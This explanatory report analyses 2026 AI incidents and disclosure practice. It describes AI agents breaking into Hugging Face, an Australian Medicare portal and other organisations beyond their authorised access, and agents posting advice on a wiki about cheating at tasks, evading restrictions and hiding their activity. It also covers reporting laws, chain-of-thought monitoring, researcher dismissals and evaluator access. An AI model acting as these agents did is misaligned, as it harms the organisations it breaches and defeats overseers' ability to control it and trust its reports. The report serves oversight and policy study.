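OpenAI took another 36 days after its first announcement to publish the technical report. When other AI executives asked for details in July, OpenAI said it would publish them after a review with outside advisers, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). That was a fair reason to wait, because an early account might have been wrong or exposed unfixed flaws. OpenAI's limit on its outside reviewers is harder to defend, because it excluded the warning signs of May and June. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to examine only 7 to 13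 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

### Medicare: a month's delay

OpenAI had asked an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards to research medical spending. The agent broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal after failing to get non-public data from another Australian health body, and it read public and non-public files on the portal. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

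OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. The size of that review may explain why the company took up to 54 days to find the breach, but not why it took another 29 days to report it. During those 29 days, the agency could have closed the portal, and anyone else who found the same flaw could have used it. OpenAI then emailed its report to an inbox for public tips, which the agency checked once a day.

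Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, complained that there was no notification until 10 September, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). He also said Altman had accepted that OpenAI's procedures were not good enough. Koch quotes Altman explaining the late disclosures: "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

OpenAI delayed disclosing the breach rather than concealing it, since it told the agency, which had not detected the breach itself. But the delay left the agency as exposed as concealment would have. The timing also invites suspicion, because OpenAI sent the email six days after the press revealed the German case.

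The Australian government was responsible for the last 14 days of the delay before the public learned. Its staff took five days to confirm the flaw and took the portal offline on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September. One official planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without the government's agreement. Keeping quiet about a flaw that is still open is legitimate, but the government had less reason to do so once the portal was offline.

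### DseWiki: the strongest case of concealment

OpenAI's agents left roughly 17,000 posts on DseWiki, a site for programmers that anyone can edit, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The site had received about 20 edits in a decade before that. The agents exchanged advice on cheating at tasks, getting round OpenAI's restrictions and disguising what they were doing. Researchers including Sydney Von Arx, head of the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, found the posts in late August.

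The Jerusalem Post's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked German website, company reveals*, a Reuters story, cites two people who said OpenAI officials had learned of the episode weeks earlier and kept it quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face. If "weeks" means at least two, they knew by 21 August, five days before OpenAI published its technical report. That report described agents passing messages inside OpenAI's own systems in May, but did not disclose that other agents were doing so on a public website.

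OpenAI replied that the German activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and so did not belong in that report. This reasonably defends the report's scope, but the company could have published a separate notice. The day after the story appeared, it acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. It also said it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents, as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. The lack of a standard might justify being unsure what to publish, but it does not justify telling no one outside the company.

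Four people also told Reuters that investigators who wanted to look more widely at what OpenAI's agents had done met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. A spokesperson said it was false that the legal team had discouraged investigation, but did not address the alleged resistance from other colleagues.

If Reuters' sources are right, OpenAI concealed the episode. The site suffered little, but regulators and other developers could have used the news that agents were teaching one another to avoid detection. The evidence about when OpenAI knew still comes mainly from anonymous insiders. The researchers found that OpenAI employees had repeatedly visited the site after the episode, but did not learn what those employees told their managers.

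### Other breaches in the United States

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used public information on two Securities and Exchange Commission websites and data from the Census Bureau in unexpected ways. That day the research lab Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack a Department of Education civil rights website. Education Week's *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026) reports that Transluce had given OpenAI some of its findings. Without knowing when OpenAI learned of each event, it is impossible to tell whether the company delayed disclosure. The article also repeats a more serious allegation from a member of Congress, that OpenAI refused to tell legislators about other incidents when they asked, which would be stronger evidence of concealment than not volunteering the information.

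On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI admitted its role at Hugging Face, Anthropic announced that its Claude models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. The tests went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the breaches itself, but whether it did so promptly depends on when it discovered them.

Education Week reports that several competing companies made similar disclosures in the days and weeks after OpenAI's. OpenAI's disclosure may have prompted them to search their logs. Another possible reason, based on Ronald Dye's model of disclosure, is that once the public knew that agents could escape, a company that said nothing looked more likely to be hiding an incident.

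### Reporting deadlines and the cases they miss

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets limits of two to 15 days, depending on severity. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists both sets of deadlines. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours and largely follows California's definitions.

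SB 53's short reporting deadline applies only to incidents that fit its categories, most of which require death or injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk. The exception covers certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the Hugging Face attack did not qualify. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called the omission a mistake. His earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, might have covered the attack. It would have required a report within 72 hours when a model acted without a user's request in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

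OpenAI, which had opposed the 2024 bill, now wants California to widen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes its request that developers monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. If the state also made such conduct reportable, the results might be:

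| Incident | SB 53 now | SB 53 with OpenAI's change | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | No | Yes | Probably |
| Medicare portal | No | Yes | Doubtful, because the model was internal |
| DseWiki | Arguable, because agents shared ways to hide | No, because anyone could edit the site | Possible |
| US government sites | No | Perhaps, for the attempted hack | Unlikely |

Under a 15-day deadline, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach by 27 August, two weeks before it emailed the agency. But that report would have gone to California, and SB 53 does not require a developer to tell the organisation its model broke into, which is usually the one that can fix the flaw.

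The EU code, which OpenAI has signed, allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. If the code applied to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had until 25 July to report it. The European Commission received a report from OpenAI about DseWiki and opened an inquiry, according to LB.ua's *Агенти OpenAI захопили німецький вікіфорум і тижнями приховували цей інцидент* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on Euronews. This does not show whether OpenAI sent the report on time.

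OpenAI published its own reporting rules on 16 September. It promised to publish incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. Incidents that affect another organisation go on a "Slow Track", for which Tom's Hardware quotes only a promise of an initial notice "as soon as possible". Delaying publication can protect the affected organisation while it repairs a flaw, but that does not justify a delay in telling it privately, and a fixed deadline for private notice would carry little security risk.

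### Models that never leave the company

The public usually learns about an AI model when its developer releases it. The developer publishes a system card, which describes the model's abilities and test results, and outsiders can try the model themselves. A model kept inside the company may get neither kind of scrutiny, even though it may have fewer safeguards and more access to the company's computers.

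The main model in the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so rules triggered by a release would not have applied to it. OpenAI has also described a model in limited internal use that got round restrictions to upload work to GitHub, a site for sharing code. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* quotes the company admitting that its existing tests had not captured such behaviour.

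Undisclosed internal models are a larger blind spot than late reporting of known incidents, because outsiders who don't know a model exists can't ask why the company is silent about it. An employee who warns them may have to reveal a trade secret first. The secrecy matters more as companies use internal models to build the next generation. A compromised model could tamper with safety research or with its successor's training data before anyone outside the company had seen either model.

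SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. New York's law will require confidential summaries too. Neither law specifies in detail what companies should disclose about the models. Charnock and colleagues propose questions in four areas: what internal models can do, how the company uses them, how it makes them safe and who governs their use. If a company can't answer every question, they would start with these four:

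- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how does it plan to respond?
- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safety measures apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training of frontier models does a human expert review, and how?

A company would report whenever its use of internal models changed significantly, and at least every 90 days. Quarterly reports alone would delay news of a change by 45 days on average, so reporting significant changes as they happen would help, but the company would decide which changes are significant. Charnock and colleagues admit that the rule could strain staff and tempt companies to rush their reports.

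Companies have legitimate reasons to resist full publication. Details about computing power could reveal a new model to competitors or push them to move faster. A description of a monitoring system could help an attacker, or the model being monitored, to evade it. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose that companies publish a summary and give sensitive details to regulators or outside evaluators in confidence. One case suggests that such access helps. An evaluator from METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

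Without that access, outsiders can't check whether a company's answers are true. Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could later expose them. The history of tobacco gives less reason for confidence, since tobacco companies made many public statements that their own files contradicted. Mandatory disclosure could also discourage a company from looking for problems it would have to report.

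The later incidents exposed a gap in the proposal. It defines an internally deployed model as one that does work shaping the company's research or infrastructure, such as writing code or running evaluations. A prototype that is only being evaluated may fall outside that definition, as the main model in the Hugging Face attack might have. Charnock and colleagues say that disclosing recent incidents would help outsiders, but none of their four priority questions covers them. A company could answer all four accurately without mentioning that its agents had broken into another organisation. The proposal could add a fifth question covering every such incident since the last report, including when the company discovered it and when it told those affected.

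## Dismissals at OpenAI and the lifetime clause at Google DeepMind, 2026

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI relied on its own safety researchers to help METR investigate. On 1 October 2026 it dismissed Tomek Korbak, METR's main technical contact at OpenAI, and his colleagues Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. All three deny this and call the stated reasons a pretext.

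### What the researchers were working on

Most advanced AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. People who monitor a model can read this text and sometimes catch the model preparing to cheat. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper that urged companies to preserve the ability to monitor models this way, and Wang was a co-author. A company could lose that ability by designing models that do more of their reasoning internally, in a form nobody can read.

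*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by the Hindustan Times, describes what happened next. In summer 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal asking companies not to adopt such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

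METR had also hired Greenblatt to help interpret the agents' logs for the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's internal messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Inside OpenAI, Korbak argued that METR would not get enough access. Mia Glaese, the vice-president for research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. In September, Rep. Greg Casar of Texas made a complaint similar to Korbak's, telling OpenAI he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope" of the investigation (Rep. Greg Casar's office, 2026).

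Wang had signed a petition asking the US government to slow AI development. She guessed that its nearly 1,400 signatories made up 8 to 10 per cent of the staff of frontier AI developers.

### The leak inquiry

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Pachocki called the report "confused", although he too worried about a race to build models that nobody could monitor. Within weeks OpenAI told staff it was investigating a leak.

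Security staff called in several employees, including Balesni, Korbak and Wang, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators said they suspected Greenblatt of the leak and wanted to read the Signal messages the researchers had exchanged with him. Some of the chats used disappearing messages, which Signal deletes after a set time. About a week later, OpenAI called the three researchers into separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. Greenblatt, who has since joined METR, denies giving confidential information to reporters.

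OpenAI may have been entitled to ask for the chats. California law generally forbids employers to request access to an employee's personal messages, but makes an exception for messages the employer reasonably believes are relevant to an investigation of misconduct. Such an inspection can still deter whistleblowers who have leaked nothing, because their phones may also hold messages to a regulator, a lawyer or a journalist.

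### What OpenAI told each of them

Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR. He complained that the company gave no details and put nothing in writing, and replied that "talking to METR was my job" (The Indian Express, 2026). According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. Both men say OpenAI also cited their use of disappearing messages.

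Wang says OpenAI gave an unrelated reason for dismissing her, that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. Financial Express quotes her as saying the company had given her this access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it. The executive's inbox was mixed with her own on her phone. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake, and she says she told the executive immediately.

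On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they denied being The Information's source and said they had dealt with outsiders in coordination with board members and executives. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to host outside auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its most capable models, and to let its safety staff keep talking openly with researchers elsewhere. They also asked for clear rules about working with outside safety organisations.

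OpenAI replied the next day that it agreed about monitoring and was finalising contracts with outside assessors. It denied that the dismissals were about raising safety concerns. It also said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", but did not describe the breach. It has not publicly identified what information the researchers mishandled, who received it or which policy they broke.

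The two sides agree on the dismissals, the Signal chats and the fact that Korbak's job involved METR. They disagree about most of the rest:

| Question | The researchers | OpenAI | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did they share confidential information with outsiders? | Never | They mishandled sensitive information | The documents and surviving messages |
| Could they use Signal? | Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice | It had not approved Signal, but this was not the only reason | The written policy and how OpenAI treated other users |
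| Did Wang misuse an executive's email? | She made one mistake and reported it | It had no problem with the access itself | Email logs and her requests to the IT department |
| Did their safety concerns lead to the dismissals? | Balesni and Korbak believe so | No | Messages among the managers who decided |

### Why the motive is hard to prove

The researchers' safety work gave OpenAI a possible motive to dismiss them, but it also made them natural suspects in a leak about how Astra reasons. Anyone investigating such a leak would start with people who understood the subject and talked about it to outsiders. At OpenAI, those were often the same people who were pressing the company to be more careful, so an honest inquiry might have started with the same people as a retaliatory one.

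OpenAI had also tolerated a good deal of criticism. thezvi quotes earlier posts in which Balesni put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10 per cent, and Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but glad to be allowed to say so. These posts make it less likely that OpenAI dismissed them simply for speaking publicly. OpenAI may still have objected to their pressure over Astra's design or METR's access, which threatened its plans more directly.

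Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who covers AI risk, argues that the reasons look like pretexts because they were weak and differed from person to person, even though the dismissals happened at the same time. The timing is poor evidence, since a company that dismisses several people after one inquiry would naturally dismiss them together, before they could warn one another or delete files. Such an inquiry might also find different reasons for dismissing each person. Wang's case is harder to explain, because if OpenAI had no problem with her access to the inbox, the reason she says it gave her cannot be the whole reason.

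The three researchers say OpenAI has never given them a written explanation, and Balesni has invited the company to write to them directly. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, which is a fair reason not to publish details but can't justify withholding them from the people concerned. Caution about a lawsuit might justify that, because anything OpenAI wrote could become evidence.

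The best evidence would be how OpenAI treated other employees who did the same things. Suppose the inquiry found twelve people who had used disappearing messages with outside researchers, and OpenAI dismissed only the three who had criticised its plans. If OpenAI had chosen three of the twelve at random, the chance of picking those three would be 1 in 220. OpenAI could still answer that their messages were worse than the others', but it would have to show why. The deleted messages make this harder for both sides, since the researchers can't use them to prove that they leaked nothing.

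Even proof of a retaliatory motive might not win a lawsuit, because most American employers can dismiss people for any reason the law doesn't forbid. SB 53 might protect Balesni's warning to a senior executive if he was a covered employee and had reasonable cause to see a specific and substantial danger. But a court could find fears about future model designs too speculative. The law would not protect messages to METR or Greenblatt, because neither is among the recipients it lists.

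No lawsuit over the dismissals has become public. The latest official step is a 29 October letter from twenty House Democrats, led by Casar. According to Constantin, they asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why sharing it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies, and wanted answers by 13 November. Individual members of Congress can't compel OpenAI to reply.

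The letter also cites a New York Times report that two employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move quickly to meet release dates. OpenAI did not mention the reported warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August, although legislators had asked about the attack.

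### Two earlier disputes

OpenAI had accused safety researchers of leaking before. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had told the board that the company's security was too weak, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on AI reasoning. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that the dismissals followed an internal investigation, but it was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked.

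Aschenbrenner later said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. In the account summarised in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, OpenAI reprimanded him for taking his security memo to the board, and later told him explicitly that it would not have dismissed him without the memo. A record of that conversation would be unusually direct evidence of motive, but OpenAI denies that his security concerns led to the dismissal. The episode may also explain why the company said so little in 2026, since, as thezvi observes, telling Aschenbrenner exactly what he had done wrong made OpenAI look worse.

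In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive. She had warned that a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT would harm users and that the company's safeguards against child exploitation were too weak, according to *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), a press release by the campaign group Demand Progress based on a Wall Street Journal report. The press release omits OpenAI's side, which the Journal also reported. The company dismissed her after a male colleague accused her of sex discrimination, and said her departure was unrelated to concerns she had raised. She called the accusation false.

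Her case differs most from the others because the alleged misconduct had nothing to do with sharing information. A court could examine the discrimination complaint without deciding whether her warnings were right. In the two leak cases, the conduct OpenAI punished was close to what safety work required, so the outcome depends much more on what the company's rules allowed. Three disputes in three years justify closer scrutiny of OpenAI, but they don't prove what happened in any of them.

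### What staff may tell an outside evaluator

Employees who work with a third-party evaluator need to know what they may reveal, and the public needs to know what the evaluator had to leave out. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model in June under a standard NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published account. METR disclosed this requirement in its note but did not say whether OpenAI had used its power to withhold approval.

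Anthropic offered better terms in October, giving six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk-assessment teams, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story published by CNA. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what they cover. METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the internal design of a model).

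Other evaluators get less access. At the lowest of Anthropic's three levels, they investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks, started at this level. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge.

The terms of METR's recent work differ considerably:

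| Work | Company's control | What METR disclosed, or may disclose, about gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Risks from internal AI agents at four companies, February to March 2026 | Companies could redact information | Except where noted, no redaction mattered to its conclusions |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, June | OpenAI had to approve the published account | It needed OpenAI's approval |
| Speed of AI progress at Anthropic, August to October | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful |
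| Pilot inside OpenAI, announced in October | OpenAI redacted some findings | Redactions took place |
| Team inside Anthropic, from October | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto | It may challenge redactions publicly |

The first row comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its statement about redactions lets readers treat the published evidence as fairly complete.

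METR's report on Anthropic's progress, published on 5 November, shows how much a company can redact from even an unusually well-informed evaluation. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a possible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says METR acknowledged that the redactions forced the public to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. According to METR's statement in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German reprint, it could publish its overall conclusions freely and disclose whether they depended on redacted material.

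Sam McCandlish of Anthropic defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what caused the speed-up would help competitors and show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the danger METR was studying. That is a serious reason to keep the details from the public, but it would not justify keeping them from a government body that could check METR's conclusions in confidence.

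METR also compared the risk report that Anthropic published in August with a private version and other internal data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Nobody outside Exxon could have made such a comparison in 1982. Anthropic allowed METR to publish the finding, which does not show that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it depends on companies for access and for free use of their models, and an evaluator that expects to need that access again has a reason to soften its criticism.

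Some evidence may never reach the evaluator. Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on AI risk, except for information about model architecture, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Architecture was Balesni's main concern at OpenAI. An Anthropic employee with the same concern could perhaps tell METR that a new model revealed less of its reasoning, but not how the model's design caused this. METR can contest the omission of a fact only if it has been told that fact, as it has with the material Anthropic redacts.

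Anthropic's rule at least tells employees where the boundary is. OpenAI insists that its policies were clear too, but the researchers described internal rules that were still developing during the Hugging Face investigation. They say Balesni consulted his managers throughout, and that Korbak believed he was following the company's rules. If their account is right, an employee could get permission for a conversation and later lose her job over how she conducted it. A better rule might read:

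> Staff assigned to an evaluation may tell the evaluator anything relevant to it except customer data, legal advice and the design details listed in the annex. They may use the company's messaging system or the evaluator's. Anyone in doubt may ask the evaluation officer, who will answer in writing within two working days. The company will not punish an employee for following that answer.

An employer can usually read messages sent on its own system. These messages give an employee a record of what she said, but the lack of privacy may discourage her from telling an evaluator that her managers are hiding something. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, which would let employees speak candidly without using Signal.

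NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings* quotes the researchers' fear that their dismissal "may be used to justify ending" OpenAI's work with outside auditors. That had not happened by late October, when OpenAI announced its pilot with METR and Redwood Research. Employees may still have become more cautious. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns, although he is a party to the dispute and has not named them. Clear written rules would reassure them more than OpenAI's endorsement of the letter, which will do little because, as thezvi points out, the company would have endorsed the recommendations whether or not it meant to follow them.

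Nolan (2026) concluded in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. That is slightly too strong, since Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems before OpenAI did, and outside researchers found the agents' messages on DseWiki. But outsiders can usually find an incident only when it leaves traces outside the company. When an incident happens entirely on a company's own computers, the public depends on the company, its evaluators and its staff to disclose it.

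### The lifetime clause in London

The three researchers OpenAI dismissed could criticise the company afterwards, because it had dropped its standard non-disparagement clause in 2024. Some of Google DeepMind's staff in London had written terms that did not allow them to criticise their employer after leaving.

On 21 October 2026 Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, told the BBC that she had resigned over Google's growing work with the American and Israeli militaries, and that in principle she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life. The same day Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had left earlier that month over the company's military work, published the clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever" and made no exception for protected disclosures. IBTimes UK reports that he had complained to the company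 about the clause in a formal protected disclosure in September, and that nothing changed.

Liguori's interview prompted current employees to check their own contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform, where some posted a "1984" emoji, a reference to George Orwell's novel. The Washington Post reviewed one of the contracts and interviewed two employees, who spoke anonymously.

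On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November a spokesperson said that Google had recently removed the post-employment part of the clause from contracts for new hires. The effect depends on when someone joined:

| | While employed | After leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Existing staff | The clause applies | The clause remains in the contract, but Google says it will not enforce it |
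| New hires | The clause applies | No non-disparagement clause |

Duties of confidentiality are separate and still bind everyone who leaves.

Staff asked Google to remove the clause from existing contracts too, according to NDTV. Under English law, a clear promise not to enforce a contract can protect someone who relies on it, but a company can often withdraw such a promise for the future with reasonable notice. An engineer who leaves in 2028 and wants to criticise Google in 2030 might also have to prove what an executive wrote on an internal system she can no longer access. A signed amendment removing the clause would avoid these problems. No further change has become public since 3 November.

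### What the clause could and could not forbid

Section 43J voids the clause where it would prevent a protected disclosure, even though the clause itself makes no exception for one. The section protects warnings of danger better than most American law does, but it leaves a lot of ordinary criticism unprotected.

Suppose a DeepMind researcher finds in repeated tests that a model gives people usable instructions for making a nerve agent. She reasonably believes that releasing the model would endanger lives and that reporting this is in the public interest. The clause can't stop her from telling her managers. Her test results should also be strong enough evidence for the law to protect her if she reports to a designated regulator, but Britain has no single AI regulator, so she may first have to work out which existing regulator is responsible.

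Telling a newspaper is harder, since she would normally have to try Google or a regulator first. The Employment Rights Act makes an exception for "exceptionally serious" failures, and a danger of mass death would probably qualify. She could then go to the press first, if she did not do it for personal gain and it was reasonable in the circumstances. A tribunal would consider whom she told, so giving the test results to one journalist would be easier to defend than publishing the instructions online.

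If she said only that Google was reckless and nobody should trust its models, section 43J would probably not help her. The Court of Appeal held in 2018 that a protected disclosure needs enough factual content to tend to show one of the failures listed in the Act, so an opinion without supporting facts doesn't qualify, even if it is sincere and correct. The clause could also forbid her to criticise Google's management, or its decision to release a lawful product too soon, unless she had facts that suggested a danger or a breach of law.

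Liguori's case is close to that boundary. Her objection to Google's military contracts was mainly moral, and the law does not protect a disclosure merely because an employee thinks her employer's business is wrong. It would be different if she revealed facts suggesting that Google's technology was helping someone commit war crimes, because the Act covers crimes committed abroad as well as in Britain. But the Act does not protect a disclosure that is itself a crime, which limits what an employee can safely reveal about classified military work.

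Google might struggle to enforce the clause even against unprotected criticism. To win substantial damages, it would have to prove that a former employee's words had cost it money. If it asked a court to stop her from speaking, the court would have to consider her right to freedom of expression. A lawsuit would also draw far more attention to the criticism. These obstacles make the clause less dangerous than it looks, but an employee can't know how a court would rule, and she would have to pay a lawyer to contest the case.

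An explicit carve-out would remove some of that uncertainty. Neel Nanda's 2022 agreement with Anthropic contained one for disclosures protected by British law, so Google could adapt that wording. A carve-out would help an employee who has evidence of danger but doesn't know about section 43J. Liguori and others who want to argue publicly that lawful work is wrong would be free to do so only if Google removed the clause.
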